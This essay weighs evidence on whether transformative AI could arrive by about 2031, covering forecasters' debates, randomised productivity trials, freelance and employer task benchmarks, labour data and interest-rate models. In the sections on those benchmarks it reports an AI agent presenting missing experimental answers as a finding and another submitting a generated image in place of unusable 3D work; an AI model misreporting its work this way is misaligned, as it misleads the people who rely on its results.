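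The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel finds it more convincing. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

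Mathematics matters even more to Patel's argument. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that this weakness is less serious in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, whereas AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes a model better. An AI that persistently tries combinations of existing ideas could therefore be worth more to AI companies than to mathematicians.

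This works only if researchers can measure what "better" means. One critic, Cindy Wu, argued that turning vague goals into measures that AI can't game is most of the work of building AGI. Patel's reply, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), lists possible measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. These measure learning well, but GPT-5's uneven scores showed that one ability can be far ahead of another. Patel says that a system able to solve a Millennium Prize problem still can't edit his videos. He expects faster AI research to close such gaps by producing better general learners, but nobody has yet observed this.

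Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In a conversation with Kokotajlo, the lead writer of AI 2027 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil argues that an intelligence explosion requires AI to keep finding better uses for a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed stock of real-world data, with gains continuing over many orders of magnitude. He puts the chance of that in the next three years at 10% to 20%. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion above 50%.

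If Erdil is right about the bottlenecks, the pace depends on things that better code can't speed up much. Companies have to build data centres before they can run larger experiments, and AI may have to work in hospitals or on building sites before developers have enough data about those jobs. In a study Patel helped to fund, better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of language-model training since 2019 than better model designs did. But the data had improved mainly because researchers learned to filter it and generate more of it artificially, which AI could learn to do as well. This weakens Erdil's argument for text, which already exists in vast quantities, but less so for jobs that leave few written records.

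The two dates also refer to different achievements. Patel's date of 2030 is for AI matching experts, while Erdil's 2040 is for full automation, including physical work. An intelligence explosion would probably bring both dates forward, and a 10% to 20% chance of one within three years is high for someone on the sceptical side.

Both sides have made predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research that year. His summer forecast was a year later. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on the video-game store Steam, and robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

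## Experiments and observations of AI at work

Tests show what AI can do once someone has prepared a task for it, but not whether using it helps people get more done at work. Simply comparing work done with and without AI can mislead, because people tend to use AI where they expect it to help. A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which tasks are done with AI.

### A coin toss for every task

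Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to do their usual work on large open-source projects, where the programmers had worked for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for it. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

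The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The table's last column applies each figure to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on time taken | A 60-minute task becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% shorter | 46 minutes |
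| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter | 48 minutes |
| Measured over 246 tasks | 19% longer | 71 minutes |

The slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, so the trial is better evidence that AI slowed these programmers down than of how much. The programmers defined their tasks before random assignment, so they couldn't make AI look good by splitting one job into several. Some earlier studies counted lines of code or completed changes, which can increase without more useful work being done.

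Screen recordings suggest that with AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that AI added little to their knowledge, and its suggestions missed unwritten conventions that they followed without thinking. Becker and colleagues wrote that programmers starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code might still gain a lot.

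The programmers were good at judging which tasks would take longest, but they were wrong about whether AI was helping, even after weeks of using it. One of them wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the result made them trust their own feeling of being faster less. This is a reason to distrust self-reported gains, including Anthropic staff's estimate that AI makes them four times as fast.

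The slowdown occurred with models from early 2025, which could often write the core of a solution but left out tests and documentation. It is very little evidence about the agents of December 2026.

### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more). The 47 newcomers took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). The central estimate for the original group had gone from a clear slowdown to a speed-up of similar size, although *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, describes that group's result as essentially unchanged.

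Although both ranges include zero, METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimate, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

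Leaving out one such task can change the result a lot. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that each take two hours without AI and 10% less time with it. A tenth task takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of more than half. If the programmer doesn't submit the tenth task, the measured saving is only 10%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for the missing cases and raises the overall estimate from about 6% to 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour large gains. The effect could be larger, but the trial can't provide evidence of that if the relevant tasks never entered the data.

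Agents also made it hard to measure the time spent on each task, because a programmer might start an agent on one task and work on something else while waiting. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Another option is to randomly assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but anyone who relies heavily on AI would have even more reason to stay away, and a fair comparison group already gets harder to recruit as people find AI more useful.

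### Freelance projects judged as a client would

Researchers can avoid this recruitment problem by giving AI a whole job and comparing its work with what a professional delivered. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly by buying past work from freelancers. The projects include animated advertisements, architectural drawings, data analysis and simple games. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

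An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Three human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed on six of the 240 projects, a rate of 2.5%. Those six accounted for 1.2% of the money that clients had paid for all 240.

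The judges agreed 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable. If two judges each passed 2.5% of the projects at random, they would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Their agreement will be more informative now that many more of the AI's projects pass.

By mid-2026 the best rate was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

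The odds of success grew about 27-fold in 13 months. If they grow as much again in the next 13, the score will be about 95% at the end of 2027, while a straight-line projection gives 80%. Both figures assume that the remaining projects aren't unusually hard and that the whole rise came from better models, although the working conditions also improved. In the mid-2026 tests, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their drafts. These conditions are closer to how a firm would use AI, so the later scores are probably a better guide to practical ability than the first ones.

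The success rate also affects whether using AI is worthwhile. Suppose a client spends an hour checking each AI attempt, and a professional redoes every failure from scratch in 11.5 hours. At a success rate of 2.5%, the average project takes 12.2 hours of human time, more than the 11.5 hours it would take without AI. At 41.3%, it takes 7.8 hours, a saving of about a third. AI can therefore improve for some time without saving any work, and then become useful fairly quickly.

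In 2025, many failures were elementary. Almost 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete, including an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. The most common problem was poor quality, which affected 46% of submissions. By mid-2026, the failures were often harder to see. Fable 5 produced a good-looking engagement ring whose prongs were too crude for a jeweller. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and submitted it because its 3D model was unusable.

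AI judges also miss such errors. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on earlier models, but the judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%. The automated judge did rank the models in roughly the right order, so a forecaster could use such a judge to see which model is best, but not to estimate how much work AI can do.

The index also complicates forecasts based on METR's time horizons. Models' success rate on METR's software tasks falls as the work gets longer, but on the index it stays flat or rises slightly. Current models can finish some long coding or digital-art jobs in minutes, yet they struggle with tasks a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a game in real time.

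Even a perfect score on the index would leave a lot of work untested. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that require talking to a client or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management. They also excluded physical work and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on the index rise, but they think its projects are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can replace a profession. Some exclusions, however, make AI look worse. Coding is one of AI's strengths, but the index omits back-end programming, the part of software that users don't see, because judges can't easily inspect it on the index's web platform.

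### Doing an employer's own tasks

Employees often have to work out what colleagues want, whereas a freelancer's brief contains everything needed for the job. To test AI on employees' work, Epoch AI gave six models 11 of its own tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

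A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the work, because the models may have met mostly the easy requirements. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every submission. In one task, GPT-6 Astra planned an experiment on other AI models but gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models' abilities. A manager who didn't check the set-up could have published a false result.

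No model met Epoch's standard, and Hong repeated this finding in November with newer models, but the result is partly due to how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops tasks once AI can do them, its scores will understate how much work AI has taken over. The chart-making task is also a small, well-documented case of a capability leading to deployment.

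### Adoption and productivity

Outside experiments, researchers have to rely on records of what people and firms do. AI assisted about 5.7% of US work at the end of 2025, according to the estimate the forecasting panel used. Claude Code alone wrote about 4% of the changes on the code-sharing site GitHub in early 2026, METR reports. Both figures measure use, not how much better or faster the work was.

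*Vibe Coding* cites records on 22,000 developers, collected by the software-analytics company Faros AI up to May 2026. Individual developers were getting more done, but code review time, bugs and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output. A team can therefore write code faster without delivering finished software any sooner, because experienced colleagues have more to check. These growth rates don't show whether the teams came out ahead, since a large percentage increase in a rare problem may matter less than a small gain in output. The teams that used AI most may also have differed from the others in ways the records don't show.

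National productivity growth varies too much from year to year to show whether AI has had an effect of this size. If people produce 20% more in the 5.7% of their work that AI assists, total output rises by about 1.1%. Spread over the three years from ChatGPT's release to the end of 2025, that is less than 0.4 percentage points a year, while American productivity growth often changes by more than a point from one year to the next.

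In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, describes how AI is already lifting growth through demand, especially in the United States and the Asian countries that supply hardware. She treats the large productivity gain as still to come. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it productively, so strong growth alone doesn't establish that AI has made workers more productive.

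### Jobs and hiring

Georgieva wrote in October 2026 that "so far, there is no apparent impact on the job market". The same article reports that in the Asia-Pacific region, employer demand has fallen by about 10% in the occupations most exposed to AI, while demand for workers who can use AI is growing. An occupation is exposed if AI could affect many of its tasks, whether by replacing workers or by helping them. The IMF estimates that about 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed, and about 60% in advanced economies.

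The two findings are compatible because a firm can recruit fewer people without dismissing anyone. Suppose the most exposed occupations make up a tenth of all jobs, and firms normally hire enough people each year to fill 15% of the positions in them. If they hire 10% fewer, employment in those occupations is 1.5% lower after a year, but total employment is only 0.15% lower, which is too small a change to notice in national figures. If the jobs reappeared elsewhere, total employment wouldn't change at all. The regional finding may not be due to AI, since weak demand for exports or a fall in technology spending could also reduce hiring in these occupations.

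A fall in hiring should affect young people first, because more of them are looking for a first job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back on hiring young programmers, which may explain part of the fall. The study partly accounts for this by adjusting for changes that affect a whole firm, but a firm short of money may stop hiring juniors first whether or not it uses AI.

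If AI is the cause, the gap between younger and older workers should widen as AI improves, and it should be largest in firms that use AI heavily. If interest rates are the cause, the gap should shrink when borrowing gets cheaper. The payroll data in the 2025 study end before companies released the agents that now do long tasks, so the data can't show which is happening.

The absence of a visible effect on total employment is still evidence against large changes. A shift of a few tenths of a per cent might not be visible in the totals, but the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs would be. Amodei warned at Davos that such a loss could happen by January 2031, and in October 2026 nothing on that scale had begun to show. The IMF's finding is therefore strong evidence that AI hasn't yet transformed the job market, but much weaker evidence about 2031, because it predates the models that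 can complete two-fifths of the freelance projects.

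## Economic models, past technologies and market prices

AI has not yet visibly changed national productivity or total employment. Economists who agree on that still disagree enormously about the next ten years. Georgieva, the head of the IMF, writes that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. Models of transformative AI often assume growth of 30% a year. Small differences in growth compound, so these forecasts describe very different worlds:

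| Growth per year | Output after ten years (today = 100) |
|---|---|
| 3%, roughly normal | 134 |
| 3.5%, with the IMF's extra half point | 141 |
| 20% | 619 |
| 30% | 1,379 |

The IMF's extra half a percentage point of growth a year would make the economy about 5% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. Growth of 20% a year would make it about six times its present size over the same period. The disagreement is mostly about how many tasks AI will take over, whether those include the research that produces growth, and how much the remaining tasks will limit growth.

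### Adding up the tasks

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, made the best-known low estimate in 2024. He treated the economy as a list of tasks. If AI makes some of them cheaper, productivity rises by roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving.

Acemoglu started from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of work tasks. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI saved about 27% of labour costs. Labour is only a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% for the whole decade. Allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn than those in the experiments lowers this to 0.53%. You On AI's web guide, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, quotes the same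 range.

The multiplication is hard to fault for small changes, but the result is only as good as the two inputs:

| Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3 points |
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 2.3 points |

The third row reproduces the IMF's figure, although the IMF may have reached it in another way. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put a range of published values into Acemoglu's formula and got anything from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68. Economists who agree on the theory can therefore produce estimates that differ almost twentyfold.

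Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI of 2023, and at least one of them now looks too low. AI already assisted about 5.7% of US work at the end of 2025, more than the 4.6% of tasks he expected it to affect by the mid-2030s. The two measures aren't identical, since people may use AI for work where it saves nothing. The formula also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, because it only counts savings on tasks that people already do. But even if AI halved the cost of half of all work, as in the bottom row, the result would fall far short of 20% growth, so explosive growth would have to come from something other than savings on existing tasks.

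### When output buys more researchers

In standard growth theory, living standards rise because people have new ideas. A richer economy can buy more machines, but it can't quickly produce more people, so the supply of researchers limits growth. AI that does research would remove that limit. Output would fund more AI, which would produce more ideas and raise output further.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reviews the models of this. In one, automating research tasks faster has the same effect on growth as a faster-growing population. Under some conditions, output in that model becomes infinite at a finite date.

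A simplified version shows how that can happen. Suppose the economy grows by 3% a year now, and the growth rate rises in proportion to output. Output takes about 17 years to double, by which time growth has reached 6%. The next doubling takes about eight years and the one after that about four. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, output becomes infinite after about 33 years. No real economy can produce infinite output, so something must stop the process before then.

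In the first five years of this example, growth rises only from 3% to 3.5%, which is exactly what the IMF's modest forecast implies. A feedback loop that eventually produces explosive growth can therefore look ordinary at first. To transform the economy by 2031, the loop would have to be much stronger than in this example, or have started already.

Most of the replies concern bottlenecks. The fullest recent collection of this work is *The Economics of Transformative AI* (edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026), which the US National Bureau of Economic Research published in September. In one chapter, Ben Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation even if AI intelligence were unlimited. Jones also finds that AI gains more from covering many tasks than from being superhuman at a few.

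Arithmetic supports his view when every product needs every kind of task. If AI does half the tasks a thousand times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, total output about doubles. If AI does 90% of the tasks five times faster, output more than triples. On this view, an AI that proves famous conjectures adds less to growth than an unremarkable one that can do nearly all the work in an office, a warehouse and a laboratory.

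Bottlenecks last only as long as AI can't do the tasks that cause them. If robots learn to run experiments and build factories, the tasks that AI still can't do will limit growth. Models of explosive growth and models of bottlenecks are therefore compatible over a long enough period. They differ on when AI will be able to do the last difficult tasks, a date that can't be derived from economic theory.

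Two other chapters affect how to judge the outcome. Pascual Restrepo shows that wages may fall towards the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, while labour's share of national income approaches zero. If a firm can replicate an accountant's work for $5 an hour of computing, it has no reason to pay a person much more. The economy could then grow very fast while most people's pay did not. Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz argue that GDP misses much of what AI provides, such as free digital services and better personalisation. A forecast of measured growth could therefore prove wrong even if AI had improved people's lives a good deal.

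In their introduction, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek explain that they told contributors to assume that transformative AI exists and to work out what follows. The volume's sixteen chapters on the consequences are therefore not evidence that transformative AI will arrive by 2031.

### Forty years to rearrange the factory

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call their position "AI as normal technology". Some people wrongly take the name to mean that AI is unimportant. In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan says that AI is transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He expects the transformation to take a couple of decades.

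Narayanan divides the process into four stages: models become more capable, companies turn the capabilities into products, early users experiment with them, and finally organisations, laws and professions adapt. The last stage is the slowest, and he thinks it has hardly begun even in software engineering, where people adopted AI unusually early.

Electricity is his main example. Steam-powered factories had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and left the rest alone, which gained them little. The large gains came when they realised that electricity could carry power wherever they needed it. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers, and the whole process took about 40 years.

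Narayanan sees similar obstacles for AI. In his team's tests, the accuracy of AI agents rose sharply over roughly two years of model releases, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks is useful if it always succeeds at the same 70%, because an employer can give it only those tasks. If it fails unpredictably three times in ten on any task, someone has to check all its work. Regulation, missing professional know-how and old computer systems are further obstacles. Some work is also inherently slow. Clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years, so at the usual pace a drug that AI discovers in 2027 would not reach patients before 2037.

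By his account, coding was only about a third of a software engineer's job. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did all the coding instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would get 1.5 times as much done, which is a large gain but far less than tenfold.

Narayanan said in the keynote that language models seemed nowhere close to making surprising connections between unrelated fields, but by October mathematicians were describing OpenAI's proofs in almost those terms. His argument about the economy, however, doesn't depend on AI being weak. He thinks today's models could already transform the economy if organisations adapted to them, and that no further laboratory breakthrough would remove the need to adapt. He makes an exception for a possible future discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, though he doubts it would put people out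 of work quickly.

People who expect faster change reply that software spreads more easily than motors and that AI can help with its own deployment. For example, it can connect old databases, write down procedures that only long-serving staff know, and train people to use it.

This reply is convincing for technical work but much less so for trials, laws and disputes about who is to blame for mistakes. The deadline of December 2031 is about nine years after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Organisations would have to adapt more than four times as fast as the factories did to complete a change like electrification by then if the right comparison is 40 years, or about twice as fast if it is 20. Doubling the speed seems quite possible, but quadrupling it across hospitals, courts and building sites would be hard to reconcile with how those institutions work. But the effects would show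 up in statistics before the process was complete, so the historical comparison doesn't rule out a visible acceleration by 2031.

### The economists' statement

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a four-sentence statement, "We Must Act Now". According to Newsday, they said AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, over "a vastly shorter time frame". They asked leaders to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

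News reports on the statement often warned that only a few years may remain to prepare. That phrase comes from Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, who is on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) quotes him as saying that steam, electricity and computers had given societies decades to adapt, while "AI may give us only a few years". The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, according to Fortune (2026), which describes the statement as an admission that the profession is flying blind.

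The list of names shows that prominent economists now take the possibility of a very large change seriously, but not that they expect one. Someone who gives the transformation a 5% chance could sign a sentence containing "may" and "could" as honestly as someone who gives it 60%. Acemoglu signed without contradicting his own published estimate, which was a gain of less than 1% in ten years. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports that most of the experts in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026 expected significant AI progress without near-term economic transformation.

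### What interest rates would do

Bond investors lose money when they are badly wrong about the distant future, so they have a stronger reason to be careful than people who sign statements or answer surveys. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore propose using long-term interest rates to see whether investors expect transformative AI.

The reasoning starts with saving. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and would rather borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save either. In both cases there are fewer savings to lend, and interest rates rise. The basic formula, which economists call the Ramsey rule, is

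r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. The term ρ measures impatience, and a risk of extinction raises it. The term σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one period to another, and economists usually put it between 0.2 and 2.

Chow and colleagues assume an impatience of 1% and a σ of 1. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real interest rate of 2%, which is close to normal. Growth of 30% a year gives a rate of 31%, which is unprecedented, and even with a σ of 2 the rate would be 16%. In survey data from 89 countries, they also find that real rates tend to be higher where forecasters expect more growth.

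These examples assume that everyone is certain of the growth rate. Investors who think explosive growth is merely possible would push yields up far less. The table uses the same values of ρ and σ and assumes growth either stays at 1% or jumps to 30% at the end of 2031.

| Chance of 30% growth from the end of 2031 | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
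| 20% | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 16.5% | 26.2% |

A small probability of a boom has a small effect on bond yields because a bond's payout would be worth very little to people who had become extremely rich. Buyers value the bond almost entirely for the case where no boom happens. A 20% chance of a boom makes a 30-year bond about 20% cheaper, which, spread over 30 years, adds only 0.7 percentage points to the annual yield.

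US inflation-protected bonds (TIPS) allow a direct comparison. The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). An August auction of 30-year TIPS reached a real yield of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years (TipsWatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026).

A yield of 2.91% does not show that investors see a 10% chance of explosive growth, even though the table matches the two, because yields also rise for other reasons. TipsWatch attributes most of this year's rise to an inflation shock. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points to jumps after the American tariffs of 2025 and the start of the war with Iran. The 30-year real yield also peaked at 4.40% between 1998 and 2001, according to Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026), and few investors then expected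 AI to transform the economy within decades. Ordinary causes can therefore move yields by more than a 20% chance of transformative AI would.

In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin says current interest rates are inconsistent with markets confidently expecting growth of 30%, or even 10%, any time soon. Growth of 5% would be astounding by recent standards, but he thinks it would be hard to detect in interest rates. He considers rapid acceleration possible in perhaps 20 years.

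Markets can also be mistaken. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote that low rates could mean either that transformative AI is far off or that investors are radically underestimating how close it is. Bond traders have no special knowledge of machine learning, and they had no more reason than the mathematicians to expect this autumn's proofs. But anyone sure that markets are wrong could profit by betting on higher rates, and such bets should make a large, obvious error less likely to last.

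The formula has exceptions. If AI creates valuable new goods, people may still want more money even when they are rich, and so may keep saving. Greater uncertainty about the future also encourages saving and lowers rates. Caleb Maresca of New York University has a model that allows for differences between households, and its abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. If Maresca is right, low yields are weak evidence against even very rapid growth.

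### Yields around model releases

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by looking at how yields change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. The formula implies that yields should rise around good news if investors expected AI to speed up growth. Yields instead fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

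Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by whether the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier or later around each one. The falls were concentrated around releases where the forecast moved earlier. This makes coincidence less likely, and the result held up in comparisons with central-bank meetings and other economic news. Investors seem to react to AI, but the direction of their reaction is puzzling.

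In the simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Neither effect is easy to believe. Thirty lasting reductions of 0.049 points would lower growth by about 1.5 points, which is most of the normal growth in consumption per person.

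One alternative is that AI gains go mainly to people who own shares, while the households whose saving determines bond prices expect to do worse. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only the developer can run, but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Open models may spread the gains more widely, which would fit this explanation, but other differences between the two kinds of release could also account for the pattern.

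Another explanation concerns government finances. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, points out that tax revenue rises with growth much more than spending does. If productivity growth were 0.1 points a year slower for a decade, the US government would lose $572 billion in revenue, while mandatory spending would fall by only $43 billion. Good news about AI makes government debt safer, so investors accept a lower yield. Kung, Paron and Lustig estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully priced it in, though they use 1.01 in a note to the article.

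Around an earlier set of 17 releases, the 10-year yield fell by 0.066 points over three days. If the estimate of 0.7 is right, investors would have had to raise their growth forecast by only about 0.01 points per release. A similar fall in yields therefore means slightly slower growth in one model and slightly faster growth in another. Bond prices can't show which model is right, and both imply a change far smaller than a tenfold acceleration.

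Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) use the same approach in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* to study why the neutral rate has risen since 2020. The neutral rate is the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, and most estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point. They added up the changes in the neutral rate in the three days around each piece of AI news and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and the rest remains unexplained.

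That is fairly good evidence against reading higher rates as a sign of growing belief in AI, at least up to 2025. The method could miss a belief that builds gradually between releases, and it doesn't cover this year's proofs. A Reuters columnist argues that long-term bonds may finally be adjusting to larger AI spending plans, and cites a study in which Barclays expects productivity and investment to raise the neutral rate. Even if the columnist is right, heavy borrowing to build data centres raises interest rates whether or not the data centres pay off.

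### Share prices and AI debt

Rising share prices are harder to interpret than bond yields as a sign that investors believe in AI, because growth affects a share's value in two opposite ways. It raises future profits, but it also raises interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today.

Suppose a company will pay shareholders $4 per share next year, the payment then grows by 3% a year, and investors require a return of 7%. The share is worth 4/(0.07 − 0.03), or $100. If AI permanently raises growth by two percentage points, for both the company and the economy, the Ramsey rule implies that the required return rises by two points divided by σ. The share is then worth $100 if σ is 1, $133 if σ is 2, and $67 if σ is 0.5. Faster growth can therefore raise share prices, lower them or leave them unchanged. A risk of extinction would lower them in every case.

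A high price for an AI company also isn't a forecast for the whole economy. The company may be taking profits from rivals, or replacing wages with software fees, without adding much to total output. Conversely, AI could transform the economy while strong competition between developers leaves their shareholders with little.

Stories also move market prices. In February 2026 an essay by the research firm Citrini, written as if from June 2028, described AI destroying so many white-collar jobs that consumer spending collapsed. Share prices fell at about the time the essay spread online. Halperin takes the fall as a sign of how far ahead investors look, though he thinks the essay's economics are incoherent. Because the essay was fiction, the fall is at least as good a sign that investors have no firm view.

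Companies' debt shows how much they are prepared to risk. According to Georgieva, the largest cloud companies' share of new investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider relatively safe) has grown from less than 1% to 10% in two years. Andrews and Farboodi cite a model by Wachter and Wachter in which spending on this scale and the industry's forecasts together imply high expected economic growth with great uncertainty. This borrowing and spending is reasonable evidence of what the executives believe, or of what they fear losing if a competitor builds first.

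It shows much less about what lenders believe. A lender gets the same interest whether AI makes a modest profit or transforms civilisation, so a bond buyer only needs to think the borrower will survive. Halperin mentions a bond of about $27 billion from Meta, which can pay its debts from advertising, so investors could buy the bond without believing anything in particular about AGI.

Some of the industry's revenue is also circular. Cloud companies invest in AI developers, which use the money to rent computing power from them. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on renting the company's servers, the cloud company reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Georgieva warns that disappointing revenue could set off losses throughout this network and spread them around the world. Such a crash would show that investors had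 paid too much or expected profits too soon, but it would not show that the technology had failed, just as the dot-com crash of 2000 did not show that the internet had failed.

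## How to tell a well-founded forecast from hype

Hype is confidence that exceeds the evidence and that people would express whether or not the claim were true. It can surround a true claim, as it did with the internet in 1999, and investors can overpay for a technology that later succeeds. Company leaders can also be sure of a technology that later fails. The five-year claim could therefore be both hyped and true, but its promoters' confidence is not a reason to believe it. Sceptics also produce hype if they would dismiss AI whatever it did.

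### How far an observation should move a forecast

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation counts for or against a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

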